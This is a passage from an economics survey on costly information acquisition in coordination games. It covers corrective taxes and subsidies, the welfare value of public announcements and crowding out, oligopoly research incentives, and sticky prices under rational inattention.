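where w* is the weight the planner would like players to use. The first term comes from the dispersion externality. The second comes from the change in how players use their signals. At the equilibrium precision of 3, w is 0.6 and w* is 0.75, so the total is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and players learn slightly too much. At a cost of 0.16, w is 0.2 and w* is a third. The total is then 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so they learn too little.

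In version (c), the planner who controls only learning would ban it. Players rely too much on their private signals, and better signals make them do so even more. The first small amount of precision raises dispersion enough to cancel the benefit of lower volatility, and players also bear the cost of learning. If the planner could also make players use the weight 0.2, a precision of 1 would be worth its cost.

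Szkup's slides report that when there is only one distortion, both kinds of planner find learning too high or too low in the same cases. With two distortions, they can disagree. In version (b) at a cost of 0.07, players choose a precision of 1.78. A planner who controls both learning and use would lower this to 1.67, while one who controls only learning would raise it to 1.82.

### Taxing learning or taxing actions

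The simplest correction is a tax or subsidy on each unit of precision, with the budget balanced by equal payments to or from all players. If the government leaves the use of signals alone, the best tax in version (b) is about 0.004 per unit, or 9% of the price of information. This tax reduces the average loss only from 0.2600 to 0.2596. If information costs 0.16 per unit, the best policy is instead a subsidy of about 0.03. In version (c), the government needs a tax of 0.21 to stop all learning, more than five times the original price. In version (a), any tax or subsidy does harm.

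Such a tax requires the government to observe how much people learn. It may be able to check what a firm spends on market research, but not how carefully its managers read the results. Angeletos and Pavan look for policies that improve the use of dispersed information without the government having to observe it. The taxes they propose depend on things that become public afterwards, such as the state and the average action.

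In one scheme of this kind, each player receives a payment proportional to a − ā, the gap between their action and the average. The rate per unit equals the effect that a small rise in the average action would have on the payoff of a player at the average. In version (c) with r = 0.5, the payment is

0.5(ā − θ)(a − ā).

If the average action is above the state, players whose actions were below average pay those whose actions were above average. The payments add up to zero. Players who anticipate them put a weight of 0.75 on the average action instead of 0.5. They then give their private signals the efficient weight and choose the efficient precision of 1, even though the government never observes what they learn.

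However, a payment can correct how players use information without correcting how much they acquire. In version (b), the payment −(ā − θ)(a − ā) makes every player choose their best estimate of the state, as the planner wants. But it also raises the precision they buy from 3 to 4, although the efficient precision is 2.54. The average loss stays at 0.26 because the extra cost of learning cancels the benefit of using information better.

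This payment fails because it is linear in the player's action, so it does not change how quickly the player's payoff falls as their action moves away from the best one. In version (b), players still lose twice as much from their own errors as the group does. The government can close this gap by paying each player 0.5(a − ā)² and collecting the total from everyone in equal shares. This cancels the reward for coordinating, and players then both use and acquire information efficiently.

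The same type of payment is wrong for version (c). There, the government could get players to use their signals efficiently by charging each of them (a − ā)² and sharing out the proceeds. But each player would then lose twice as much from their own errors as the group does, and would buy far too much information. In the table, both payments lead to efficient use in both versions.

| Version | Payment | Precision players buy | Average loss, with learning costs |
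|---|---|---|---|
| (b) | None | 3 | 0.260 |
| (b) | Linear in the action | 4 | 0.260 |
| (b) | Quadratic in the action | 2.54 | 0.243 |
| (c) | None | 3 | 0.280 |
| (c) | Linear in the action | 1 | 0.240 |
| (c) | Quadratic in the action | 3.07 | 0.264 |

To make the linear payments, the government has to observe each action, the average action and, eventually, the state. It does not need to observe the state to make the quadratic payments. Neither policy requires it to know what information costs, but it must know which version of the game people are playing. It cannot learn this from their behaviour before the policy, so it needs separate evidence about who gains and who loses when people's actions differ.

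### Subsidies that vary with the state

Governments face a similar problem when they subsidise investment. *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2025) studies firms that must decide whether to adopt a new technology, such as one based on AI, before they know how profitable it will be. Each adopter makes the technology more productive for the others. If the firms' information is fixed, a constant subsidy to adopters can make their decisions efficient. The subsidy should equal the spillover expected by a firm at the threshold for adopting.

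But a constant subsidy gives firms the wrong incentive to learn. Suppose that in a good economy, a firm that adopts the technology gains 1 after costs and benefits other firms by 3. In a bad economy, the firm loses 5 and benefits the others by 1. The total is 4 in a good economy and −4 in a bad one, so firms should adopt if they think a good economy is more likely. When both are equally likely, the expected spillover is 2. A constant subsidy of 2 changes the firm's own payoffs to 3 and −3, so it adopts when it should. However, avoiding a mistake is worth only 3 to the firm but 4 to society, so the firm has too little reason to learn.

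The government can solve this by paying the actual spillover, 3 in a good economy and 1 in a bad one. The firm's payoffs then match society's in both cases. Colombo and colleagues prove that a subsidy of this form produces efficient learning and investment in their model, even though the government cannot verify what firms learn or how they use it. If the government doesn't know what information costs, it cannot work out in advance how many firms will invest in each state of the economy. The subsidy must then also depend on what firms actually do.

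These results assume that firms do not learn from prices or from each other. For financial markets, where traders do learn from prices, Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) find in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* that in general no policy based only on the price and each trader's own volume can correct inefficiencies in both learning and trading.

### Market power in business-cycle models

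Llosa and Venkateswaran ask whether firms learn the right amount about the whole economy. In their model, each firm makes a different product and has some power over its price. Productivity rises and falls for all firms together, and each firm can pay for a private signal about it. They find that market power makes information less valuable to firms than to society, because a firm's customers get some of the benefit of its better decisions.

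This is the only problem when firms choose how much labour to hire before they know productivity. They hire too little on average because of their market power, but hiring responds to their signals exactly as a planner would want. Given what firms know, the business cycle is efficient. Firms nevertheless learn too little. Let e measure how easily customers switch between products, so that firms charge e/(e − 1) times their marginal cost, and let output rise with labour to the power 1/d. The value of information to society, as a multiple of its value to the firm, is then

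1 + d / ((e − 1)(d − 1)).

If d is 1.5, information is worth 1.6 times as much to society as to the firm when firms charge 20% more than marginal cost, and 1.3 times as much when they charge 10% more. Because firms learn less than the efficient amount, they also respond less to changes in productivity than they otherwise would. A constant subsidy on revenue, 20% in the first case, corrects both the level of hiring and the amount of learning.

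When firms instead set prices before they know productivity, they may learn too much or too little. Their prices respond too much to private signals, which makes it harder for other firms to predict their own costs, and no firm takes that into account. This excessive response also raises the value of information to the firm relative to its value to society, while market power still lowers it. Firms learn too much if customers switch easily between products, because market power is then weak and the excessive response to signals is worse.

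Llosa and Venkateswaran (2015) conclude that a constant revenue subsidy, the standard remedy for market power, can reduce welfare when firms choose how much to learn. In this case, the subsidy removes the distortion that holds learning back but leaves the one that encourages too much of it. In the 2013 slides, the best subsidy is less generous when productivity is high, which makes firms' prices respond less to their signals.

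*Efficiency Under Endogenous Information Choice*, the published version (Llosa and Venkateswaran, 2022), combines subsidies of this kind with a monetary policy that aims for lower prices in booms and higher prices in recessions. Colombo and colleagues describe a different solution that Angeletos and Jennifer La'O proposed in 2020. In their model, monetary policy makes it optimal for firms to ignore their private information when they set prices. A revenue subsidy that offsets market power is then enough to make firms learn the efficient amount, and they use what they learn in other decisions.

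## How public announcements displace private learning

An authority such as a central bank can raise the common precision q by publishing better forecasts or statistics. Morris and Shin found that this can make the group worse off even if publishing costs nothing. They assumed that players' private signals are fixed. When players choose how much to learn, a better announcement also leads them to acquire less private precision, and this often reverses the result.

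### Morris and Shin's result

In Morris and Shin's version of the game, version (b), the average loss before learning costs is 1 − r times the mean squared distance between actions and the state. With the equilibrium weight on private signals, this mismatch loss is

(1 − r)(q + (1 − r)²t) / (q + (1 − r)t)².

Its derivative with respect to q has the same sign as (2r − 1)(1 − r)t − q. A little more common precision therefore does harm when

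q < (2r − 1)(1 − r)t,

which is possible only if r is above 1/2.

A more precise announcement reduces the error in the common estimate, which helps players if their weights stay fixed. But it also makes them put more weight on the common estimate, which they already weight too heavily. The harm from this shift outweighs the benefit of the smaller error if players care a lot about coordination and the common estimate is poor compared with their private signals. The table shows this for r = 0.75 and t = 16.

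| Common precision q | Players' weight on the common estimate | A pure forecaster's weight | Mean squared error of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.043 |

If players have no other shared information, the authority in this example should publish only if it can achieve a precision above 8. Morris and Shin conclude more generally that an authority whose precision is limited should publish either as precisely as it can or not at all. They mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures made financial markets too volatile.

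### Svensson's objection

Lars Svensson (2006) accepts the algebra in Morris and Shin (2002) but argues that it supports transparency. He points out that (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never more than 1/8, the value it takes at r = 0.75, so more public precision can do harm only if each player's private signal is more than eight times as precise as the public one. At r = 5/8 or 7/8, it would have to be almost eleven times as precise. Svensson considers this very unlikely because central banks spend far more on economic data than any private forecaster does, and he cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones.

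Svensson also showed that an announcement is better than no public information if its precision is above (2r − 1)t, which is always less than t. An announcement as precise as a private signal therefore always helps. In practice the threshold is lower, since people have some shared information even when the central bank announces nothing.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in their reply, published in the same journal issue, but noted that the required precision can be high when r is close to 1. At r = 0.85, for example, the announcement must be at least 70% as precise as a private signal. They also gave an example in which private signals share an error, as might happen if everyone has absorbed the same mistaken conventional wisdom.

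In the example, there are two players and r = 0.5. The central bank has two sources, one of which contains the shared error. If the sources are equally precise, announcing their average gives an error variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for announcing only the source without the shared error. But players' actions have a higher mean squared error with the average (0.39) than with the single source (0.35), because the average includes an error that is already in the players' own signals.

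This result depends on how much of the shared error reaches the bank. Svensson preferred to assume that the bank's contaminated source contains only as much of that error as the private signals do, which would be true if the bank surveyed the players and averaged their answers. Under this assumption, publishing the bank's best estimate reduces the mean squared error to 0.20.

### The crowding-out formula

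When players can choose their private precision at a constant cost c per unit, they buy, as before,

t = 1/√c − q/(1 − r),

so each unit of common precision removes 1/(1 − r) units of private precision. Economists call this crowding out. It removes two units at r = 0.5, almost seven at r = 0.85 and half a unit at r = −1.

The equilibrium condition from earlier sets c equal to ((1 − r)/(q + (1 − r)t))², so q + (1 − r)t must stay constant as common precision q rises. When actions are complements, a unit of private precision t adds only 1 − r to this sum, so players give up more than one unit of it for each unit of common precision they gain. They therefore know less about the state. In the running example, where r = 0.5 and c = 0.04, raising q from 1 to 1.5 cuts t from 3 to 2, and a player's total precision falls from 4 to 3.5.

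Under Morris and Shin's measure, the mismatch loss rises from 0.14 to 0.16, whereas it would have fallen to 0.125 if players had kept their old signals. But their spending on learning falls from 0.12 to 0.08, so the total loss falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

In *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, Colombo and Femminis (2007, published 2008) prove that the saving on private signals always outweighs the extra mismatch in this model. While players are still buying private signals, each unit of common precision lowers the total loss by exactly c, however much they want to coordinate.

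The conclusion thus depends on whether the saved costs count. They should count if better public statistics free a firm's analysts to do other useful work. But if firms buy their information from a vendor who can copy it at almost no cost, most of what they save is income the vendor loses.

The effect on mismatch also depends on the payoffs. The table compares the three versions of the game from the previous section when q rises from 1 to 1.5. Players behave identically in all three.

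| | Loss before learning costs | Loss with learning costs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Basic loss | 0.20, unchanged | 0.32 to 0.28 |
| (b) Zero-sum coordination | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.26 to 0.24 |
| (c) Distance from target | 0.16 to 0.14 | 0.28 to 0.22 |

In version (c), the better common estimate would cut the loss before learning costs from 0.16 to 0.125 if players kept their old signals. Crowding out raises that loss to 0.14, which is still below 0.16, so the group gains even before we count the savings in learning costs.

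### When public precision is also costly

Colombo and Femminis also ask how much an authority should publish if it has to pay for precision. They assume that private agents can adjust their information faster than public bodies, so the authority moves first.

Suppose that in the running example q = 1 comes entirely from the shared prior, and each unit of public precision costs p per player. While players are buying private signals, a unit of public precision saves 0.04. They stop buying at q = 2.5, which leaves no private learning to displace, so the value of a unit jumps to 0.08 and then gradually declines. If an authority publishes at all, it should therefore raise q above 2.5.

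Raising q is worthwhile for any p up to about 0.047, even though private precision costs only 0.04. At p = 0.04, the authority would raise q to about 3.5, reducing the total loss, including its own spending, from 0.26 to 0.243.

Colombo and Femminis (2011), in *The Welfare Implications of Costly Information Provision*, extend this analysis to other payoffs. With linear costs, either the authority provides all the new information or the players do. When players have a stronger wish to coordinate, public precision can be the better choice even if it is much costlier than private precision. They reach the opposite conclusion for activities that cause pollution or congestion, where actions are substitutes. In these cases, people align their actions too closely, and better public information makes this worse.

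### If each unit of precision costs more than the last

Public information can again be harmful if the marginal cost of private precision rises with the amount bought. As players buy less, their marginal cost falls, so they cut back less than they would if it were constant. If the cost in the running example were proportional to t², with the same marginal cost at t = 3, a small increase in q would reduce private precision by about 1.1 times that increase, instead of 2 times.

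*The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2014) proves that with any strictly convex cost, more public precision raises the total loss for some values of r and q. If the cost is proportional to t^m, this can happen when r is above (m + 1)/(2m). As m grows, this threshold falls towards 1/2, its value when private signals are fixed.

Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, gives the corresponding thresholds when saved costs don't count.

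| Cost of private precision | Harm is possible, counting saved costs | Harm is possible, ignoring saved costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to t | Never | r above 0 |
| Proportional to t² | r above 0.75 | r above 0.25 |
| Proportional to t³ | r above 0.67 | r above 0.33 |
| Private precision fixed | r above 0.5 | r above 0.5 |

Crowding out thus makes harm less likely in the column where we count the savings and more likely in the column where we ignore them.

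An announcement can harm players. For example, suppose r = 0.9 and a signal of precision t costs 0.0005t². With no common information, players buy a precision of 10. If an announcement raises q from 0 to 0.44, they cut this to 7.3 and save 0.023. But the mismatch loss rises by 0.027, from 0.010 to 0.037, so they are slightly worse off. Further increases in q reduce the total loss.

According to Colombo and colleagues, when an announcement makes players learn less, this crowding out adds to the announcement's value if they were learning too much, given how they use their signals, and reduces it if they were learning too little.

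Both cases occur in version (b). At a cost of 0.04 per unit, players learn slightly too much, and a small increase in q is worth 0.032 per unit if private precision is fixed and 0.040 if it can adjust. At a cost of 0.16, they learn too little, and the increase is worth 0.256 if private precision is fixed but only 0.16 if it can adjust.

Rising marginal costs give results between these extremes. With the quadratic cost described above, the first of these increases would be worth about 0.036. Ui's 2022 paper shows that for any convex cost, the value of public precision, measured per unit fall in dispersion, is a weighted average of its values with a linear cost and with fixed private signals. The value with fixed signals gets more weight when the marginal cost rises faster.

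### Publishing without knowing what learning costs

An authority may not know what private information costs, and so may not know how much learning its announcements would displace. Ui considers a cautious authority that judges each level of public precision by the highest total loss that any convex cost of learning could produce. In Morris and Shin's version of the game, this worst-case loss always falls as public precision rises.

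The proof starts from the fact that the worst-case cost function is linear. Suppose players buy a precision of 3, where the marginal cost is 0.04. They pay 0.12 in total if the cost is linear, but only 0.06 if it is quadratic, because the earlier units are cheaper. The authority therefore needs to consider only linear costs, and with those, more public precision always helps.

The worst linear cost is so high that nobody buys private information. The loss is then (1 − r)/q, which falls as q rises. Ui presents the result as a new argument for central bank transparency, but the argument is only as strong as the reasons for judging announcements by this worst case. A bank that knows its audience is well informed has less reason to judge them this way.

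With other payoffs, the cautious policy can differ more sharply from the best policy for a known cost. Ui shows that if the group benefits when the average action varies more, for example by following the state more closely, a cautious authority should publish everything. If the authority knows the cost, however, it should publish nothing for some costs.

### Harm caused by crowding out

In Morris and Shin's result, public announcements do harm because players overreact to them. Announcements can also do harm by displacing private learning, as Ui finds in the model of flexible learning with a mutual-information cost. Under that cost, each additional unit of precision costs less than the last, so this displacement is stronger than with a linear cost when actions are complements.

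In version (b) with r = 0.5 and an information price of 0.4, players buy a private precision of 0.6 when q = 1.2. If q rises to 1.25, they buy nothing. Their total precision falls from 1.8 to 1.25, and their total loss rises from 0.381 to 0.400, even though they no longer pay for information. If they had kept their private signals, the more precise announcement would have helped them.

Ui finds that more public information reduces the total amount players know when actions are complements and increases it when they are substitutes. When r = 0, public information replaces private information one for one, so the total stays the same.

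In Morris and Shin's game, harm becomes possible at a lower r than with fixed private signals. Ui's general condition implies a threshold of about 0.38 for version (b), rather than 0.5. But the first improvements to a very poor common estimate always help, because players would otherwise spend a great deal on learning. Publishing nothing is therefore never the best policy if the shared prior is imprecise enough.

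A public announcement can thus do harm whether it crowds out a little private learning or a lot. With convex costs, players may save too little on learning to make up for their overreaction to the announcement. With a mutual-information cost, they may give up private information that was worth more to the group than it cost.

### When more announcements mean less listening

So far players have received every announcement for free. In Ryan Chahrour's *Public Communication and Information Acquisition* (2014), an authority chooses how many public signals to release, and players choose how many to observe. They see a random selection of the released signals. If players want to coordinate, releasing more signals can lead them to observe fewer. The best number to release is above zero but differs from the number that makes players learn the most.

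The basic game with r = 0.5 and a prior of precision 1 shows why. Suppose each announcement also has precision 1 and costs 0.3 to read. If there is only one, reading it is worth 0.5 to a player when everyone else reads it, so everyone reading it is an equilibrium. If the authority issues hundreds and players choose which to read at random, two players will rarely read the same one, so each announcement is less useful for predicting what others will do. It then works like a private signal and is worth only about 0.22, even if everyone else reads one, so nobody reads any.

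Aoyagi (2024), in *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition*, finds that as public information in an asset market improves, traders' demand for private information first rises and then falls. Public information can therefore encourage private learning as well as displace it. This may help explain why free and paid information exist side by side.

Crowding out in such a market can also harm people who aren't trading. *More is Less* studies managers who learn about their own companies' prospects from share prices. If companies' internal information becomes easier to obtain, traders may do less research into outside conditions, and prices then contain less information that managers don't already have. The paper tests this using the introduction of EDGAR, the online system that gave the public free and immediate access to American companies' filings.

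## Firms that set prices or quantities

The modeller picks r in the basic game, but in a market r follows from how similar the products are, how costs rise with output, and whether firms commit to a quantity or a price.

Suppose many small firms each make one variety of a product. A firm that produces x can sell it at a price of

d − (1 − s)x − s x̄,

where d is the unknown strength of demand and x̄ is average output. The number s measures how easily one variety replaces another. It is 0 for unrelated products and 1 for identical ones. Marginal cost is mx, so m = 0 means that unit costs are constant (and here zero).

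If firms choose quantities, which economists call Cournot competition, the slope of the best reply is

r = −s / (2(1 − s) + m).

If they choose prices and then produce whatever customers order (Bertrand competition), it is

r = s(1 − s + m) / (2(1 − s) + m).

The state θ is the action that everyone would choose if they knew d, which is a fixed multiple of d.

| Substitutability s | Slope of marginal cost m | r when firms choose quantities | r when firms choose prices |
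|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.825 |

With constant unit costs, r cannot exceed 1/2 in this market, even if the products are almost identical. Several earlier results, such as the harm from announcements when private signals are fixed, require r above 1/2, so competition for customers alone cannot produce them here. Rising marginal costs could raise r above 1/2, because firms are more reluctant to undercut their rivals when the extra orders cost more per unit to fill.

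### Research by rival producers

*Optimal Research for Cournot Oligopolists* (Li, McKelvey and Page 1985, published in 1987) studies firms that make identical products at a constant unit cost. Each firm pays for research into demand, sees how much research its rivals have done but not what they found, and then chooses its output. Research changes only how closely output follows demand, not expected output.

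Suppose the price is d minus total output, the prior precision of d is 1, and research costs c per unit of precision. As the number of firms grows, their total research approaches 1/√c − 2. A central body that did all the research and set total output would choose a research level of 1/√(2c) − 1. Together, the firms do more research than the central body would at c = 0.04 (3 units against 2.54) and less at c = 0.16 (0.5 against 0.77).

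Consumers gain when output follows demand, but firms ignore that gain, so a monopolist always does too little research. But when a firm has rivals, part of what it gains from research comes out of their profits, and this can push total research above the efficient level.

Li and colleagues find that the market remains inefficient even when firms do the right total amount of research, which they attribute to firms not pooling their findings. At c = 0.04, total output gives the average finding a weight of 0.6, while someone who had read every firm's report would give it 0.75. But with constant unit costs only total output matters, so the firms could reach 0.75 without exchanging reports if each acted on its own report as a price-taker would. They hold back because extra output lowers the price they receive, and even a small firm does so because it is the only one that can act on its own findings.

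These results depend on rivals seeing each other's research. Firms learn less when they learn in secret, so Hauk and Hurkens warn that policies based on observed research would tax research too heavily or subsidise it too little.

### Large markets with rising costs

Vives (1988), in *Aggregation of Information in Large Cournot Markets*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about large markets in which marginal costs rise with output. Such a market does as well as any arrangement in which firms act only on their own signals. Each firm is too small to affect the price, and the price equals what consumers would pay for one more unit, so a firm's gain from producing another unit equals the social gain. A later textbook chapter on the model, *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms*, shows that firms also buy the efficient amount of information.

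Suppose the firms sell identical products with m = 1, which makes r = −1. The prior precision of d is 1, and information costs 0.02 per unit. Each firm then buys a precision of 2. The table compares this with the precision that would maximise the firms' joint profits. Gains are per firm, relative to a market in which nobody learns.

| | Firms choose separately | Firms maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
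| Precision | 2 | 0.96 |
| Gain in profit, after research costs | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| Gain to consumers | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| Total gain | 0.160 | 0.145 |

Firms would like to agree to do less research, but consumers would lose if they did. At the equilibrium, a small increase in every firm's precision is worth 0.02 per unit, of which consumers receive 0.016. The equilibrium amount of learning is efficient only because it benefits consumers.

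The market still falls short of what firms could achieve by pooling their signals. If firms in a very large market did so, they could learn d almost exactly at a negligible cost per firm, and the total gain would be 0.25. Firms that don't pool produce different amounts because their signals differ, so some produce at a higher marginal cost than others.

When marginal cost is constant, the model with a continuum of firms has no equilibrium. Competition drives profits to zero, which leaves nothing to pay for research. But if no firm does research, a single informed firm could make unlimited profits by producing enormous amounts whenever it expects a price above cost. The chapter reports that an equilibrium exists with finitely many firms and approaches full efficiency as the market grows.

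Li and colleagues, by contrast, find inefficiency in the limit with the same kind of costs, because they add firms to a market of fixed size. In the chapter, the number of consumers grows as well. If a market with c = 0.04 becomes a hundred times larger, the formula for total research gives 48 units instead of 3. Together, the firms then know demand almost exactly, and they spend much less on research per consumer.

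### When products differ

Firms whose products differ keep some power over their prices even in a large market. Myatt and Wallace (2015) find in *Cournot competition and the social value of information* that such firms acquire too much information and use it too little.

Both errors arise because consumers benefit when output varies. If a firm's output varies randomly, customers gain by buying more when the product is cheap and less when it is expensive. In the market described above with m = 0, their gain is half of the firm's loss from this variation. When a firm improves its signal without changing how strongly it responds, half of its gain therefore comes at its customers' expense, which gives it too much incentive to learn. Customers also gain when output follows demand, but the firm ignores this benefit and responds too weakly.

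The firms as a group would prefer to respond even less to their information, because when they all expand together, each lowers the price the others receive. They would also like to rely less on public signals, which make their outputs move together. Consumers would prefer that firms do more of both. Myatt and Wallace conclude that total welfare would rise if firms responded more to their information but relied less on its most public parts.

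### Who gains when firms set prices

Consumers usually lose when price-setting firms learn about demand, because the firms then charge more when demand is high. The table shows the effect of giving every firm a free signal of precision 3 when s = 0.5, m = 0 and the prior precision of d is 1.

| | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Change in profit | +0.198 | +0.142 |
| Change in consumers' gains | +0.174 | −0.186 |
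| Change in the total | +0.372 | −0.044 |

Myatt and Wallace (2018) prove in *Information Use and Acquisition in Price-Setting Oligopolies* that with constant unit costs, society would be better off if price-setting firms ignored all new information about demand. A firm that chooses its output has to learn about demand to produce more when customers want more, whereas a firm that holds its price fixed automatically sells more when demand rises. Raising the price cancels part of this useful response. If marginal costs rise with output, some price response is desirable because large swings in output are expensive.

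Firms and consumers also have conflicting interests over which sources of information firms should use. Firms would profit if they all relied more on public signals, because each gains from a high price when its rivals' prices are high too. Consumers benefit when prices differ, because they can switch to whatever is cheap. Relying more on public signals would also raise total welfare, but so would using less information overall.

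These firms divide a fixed amount of attention among sources, and as before they follow only the clearest ones. They follow fewer sources as competition becomes stronger, because r rises. A firm's size also affects r. With constant costs and s = 0.8, r is 0.4 for a negligible firm but 0.33 for one that owns half of all the varieties, because the larger firm's own prices make up much of the average. Small firms therefore follow fewer and clearer sources than their large rivals. Large firms respond more to new information, and they also have more reason to acquire it unless marginal costs rise steeply.

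### Planning dates and sticky prices

Macroeconomists use price-setting games to explain why prices respond slowly to changes in total spending. Hellwig and Veldkamp build on a model by Ricardo Reis (2006), in which firms can change their prices at any time but must pay a fixed cost to update their information. When a firm pays this cost, or "plans", it learns everything that has happened to demand up to that date, then learns nothing more until it plans again.

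Consider a piece of news that raises demand by 1, and let f be the share of firms that have planned since it arrived. Firms that know the news raise their prices by some amount h, and the others do nothing, so the average price rises by fh. The informed firms' best reply is h = (1 − r) + rfh, which gives

h = (1 − r) / (1 − rf).

A firm that missed the news sets its price too low by h. Demand is a random walk whose variance grows by σ² each quarter, so the firm's expected loss at any moment is

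L = σ² × the integral of ((1 − r)/(1 − rf))² over the period since it last planned,

where f is higher for older news. When r is positive, L rises with f, so a firm loses more from being out of date when other firms are up to date. At r = 0.85, a quarter's worth of missed news costs 0.0225σ² if no other firm knows it and σ² if all of them do, which is 44 times as much.

Suppose first that firms stagger their planning, with an equal share of them planning at every moment. Two effects then slow the average price. Informed firms respond cautiously because many others have not heard the news. And because others respond little, each firm loses less by staying out of date, so all of them plan less often. With Hellwig and Veldkamp's numbers, firms plan about every 5 quarters when r = 0 and every 10 to 11 quarters when r = 0.85. (As in the static game, this comparison depends on the units in which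 the cost of information stays fixed.)

On a ten-quarter cycle with r = 0.85, the average price absorbs 13% of a change in demand after five quarters, 38% after eight, and all of it after ten. If r were 0, it would absorb 50% after five quarters.

### When every firm plans on the same date

Firms may also all plan on the same date instead of staggering their planning. No firm then wants to plan even a little later than the rest, or much earlier, so any date within a range can be an equilibrium.

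Hellwig and Veldkamp calculate that, at r = 0.85, firms could all plan as often as every 3.2 quarters or as rarely as every 64. Between planning dates the average price does not respond to demand, and at the next date it jumps by the full amount of the accumulated change. When r is negative, firms never plan together, because each prefers to learn when the others don't.

Economists assume a high r to make prices adjust slowly, but a high r also gives firms a reason to plan at the same time, and then prices don't adjust gradually. Hellwig and Veldkamp note that earlier models of staggered price changes contain mechanisms that keep firms from moving together, which could be added to models of costly planning. Without such a mechanism, gradual adjustment depends on assuming that firms stagger their planning.

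There is some evidence that firms synchronise certain decisions. Hellwig and Veldkamp cite Giovanni Olivei and Silvana Tenreyro, who found that monetary policy has faster and stronger effects early in the year and attributed this to synchronised wage changes. That evidence is about when wages change, though, not when firms gather information.

### Attention to the firm and to the economy

Prices can also adjust slowly because firms pay more attention to other conditions. In *Optimal Sticky Prices under Rational Inattention* (2009), Bartosz Maćkowiak and Mirko Wiederholt study firms that divide limited attention between firm-specific and economy-wide conditions. Firm-specific conditions usually vary more, so firms watch them more closely. Prices then respond strongly to firm-specific changes and weakly to changes in total spending.

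A simple static example shows how r strengthens this effect. The firm-specific part of a firm's ideal price has a variance of 16, total demand has a variance of 1, and the firm can process four bits of information. It does best to divide these bits so that the same variance remains in both parts of its ideal price. When r = 0, its price reflects 98% of a firm-specific change and 75% of a change in total demand. When r = 0.5, total demand matters less to each firm because other firms respond weakly to it, so all firms shift attention toward firm-specific changes. The average price then reflects only 50% of a change in total demand.

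Hellwig and Veldkamp attribute the unique equilibrium in Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model to private errors and a continuous choice of precision. In the simple version, the fixed stock of attention also helps make the equilibrium unique. If firms instead face a cost proportional to mutual information, there can be three equilibria when r is above 1/2. With a fixed stock, a firm that pays more attention to the economy must pay less to its own conditions, which makes additional attention to those conditions more valuable. This limits how far firms follow one another, and there is only one equilibrium at any r below 1.

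How much firms should learn in such an economy depends on who bears the losses from their pricing errors. Colombo and colleagues apply their efficiency test to a monetary economy with rigid prices, in which firms have different information about productivity. Random price differences lead customers to buy too much from some firms and too little from others. If firms used their information efficiently but society's loss from these differences were 1.5 times the firms' loss, the efficient precision in the running example would be 4.1 instead of 3.

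Central banks can also influence how public the economy's information is. Myatt and Wallace's *Central Bank Communication Design in a Lucas-Phelps Economy* (2014) studies this in the island economy from the first section, where producers supply more when their local price is above the average price they expect. With r = 0.5 and private signals of precision 3, the variance of that gap is 0.016 when the common precision is 0.2, 0.030 when it is 1, and 0.014 when it is 4. Producers who share very little information assume that others have seen much the same as they have, and those who share a lot nearly agree. At intermediate levels, many producers believe they have noticed something the average price does not yet reflect, and they change their output in response. A moderately informative announcement may therefore make output less steady, even though a very precise one would make it steadier.

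## Learning from prices and from other people's choices

In the models so far, people choose their actions without seeing what others have done. In practice they often have a rough idea. Firms read surveys of what other firms charge, and traders see prices that reflect other traders' orders. Someone who makes the effort to learn about the state and then acts on that knowledge reveals part of it to everyone who sees the result. Since they get no reward for informing others, people may learn too little.

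### How actions pass on information

*Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) describes a sequence of groups that all try to estimate the same state. Nobody wants to coordinate (r = 0), so people affect each other only through information. Each group's members have private signals and also see the average actions of earlier groups with random errors of precision b.

If a group puts weight w on its private signals, its average action is wθ + (1 − w)z, where z is the common estimate. Later groups know z and w, so they can subtract (1 − w)z from the noisy average they observe and divide the rest by w. This leaves the state θ plus the error divided by w, a signal of precision w²b. The table starts from a common precision of 1 and gives every group private signals of precision 3, with b = 6.

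| Group | Common precision q | Weight w on private signals | Precision passed on, w²b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The more people know in common, the less they rely on their own signals, and the less their actions reveal to the next group. If every group had revealed as much as the first, common precision would exceed 3,000 by the thousandth group. Once common precision q is large, each group adds about t²b/q² to it, so q³ grows by about 3t²b with each group. Common precision then grows with the cube root of the number of groups, so doubling it takes eight times as many groups.

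Vives (1997), in *Learning from Others*, compares this process with what a team would do if its members shared the goal of accurate estimates in every period. People in the market put too little weight on their private signals. If there were only two groups in the example, the team would have the first group put a weight of 0.81 on its private signals instead of 0.75. The first group's estimates would be slightly worse, but the second group would learn more from them. No member of the first group has a reason to accept a less accurate estimate, because one person's action does not change the average.

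Learning can stop completely if people have only a few actions to choose from. Vives retells an example from Abhijit Banerjee in which 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants. Before anyone gets private news, restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Then 99 people get news in favour of B, and one gets news in favour of A. If that one person chooses first, they pick A. The second person's news cancels the first's, so A's slight advantage decides the matter and the second person also picks A. The second person would have picked A with either kind of news, so the third learns nothing from that choice and picks A for the same reason, as does everyone after. When an action can be any number, as in the model above, it always reveals a little of what the person knows.

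### When private signals have to be bought

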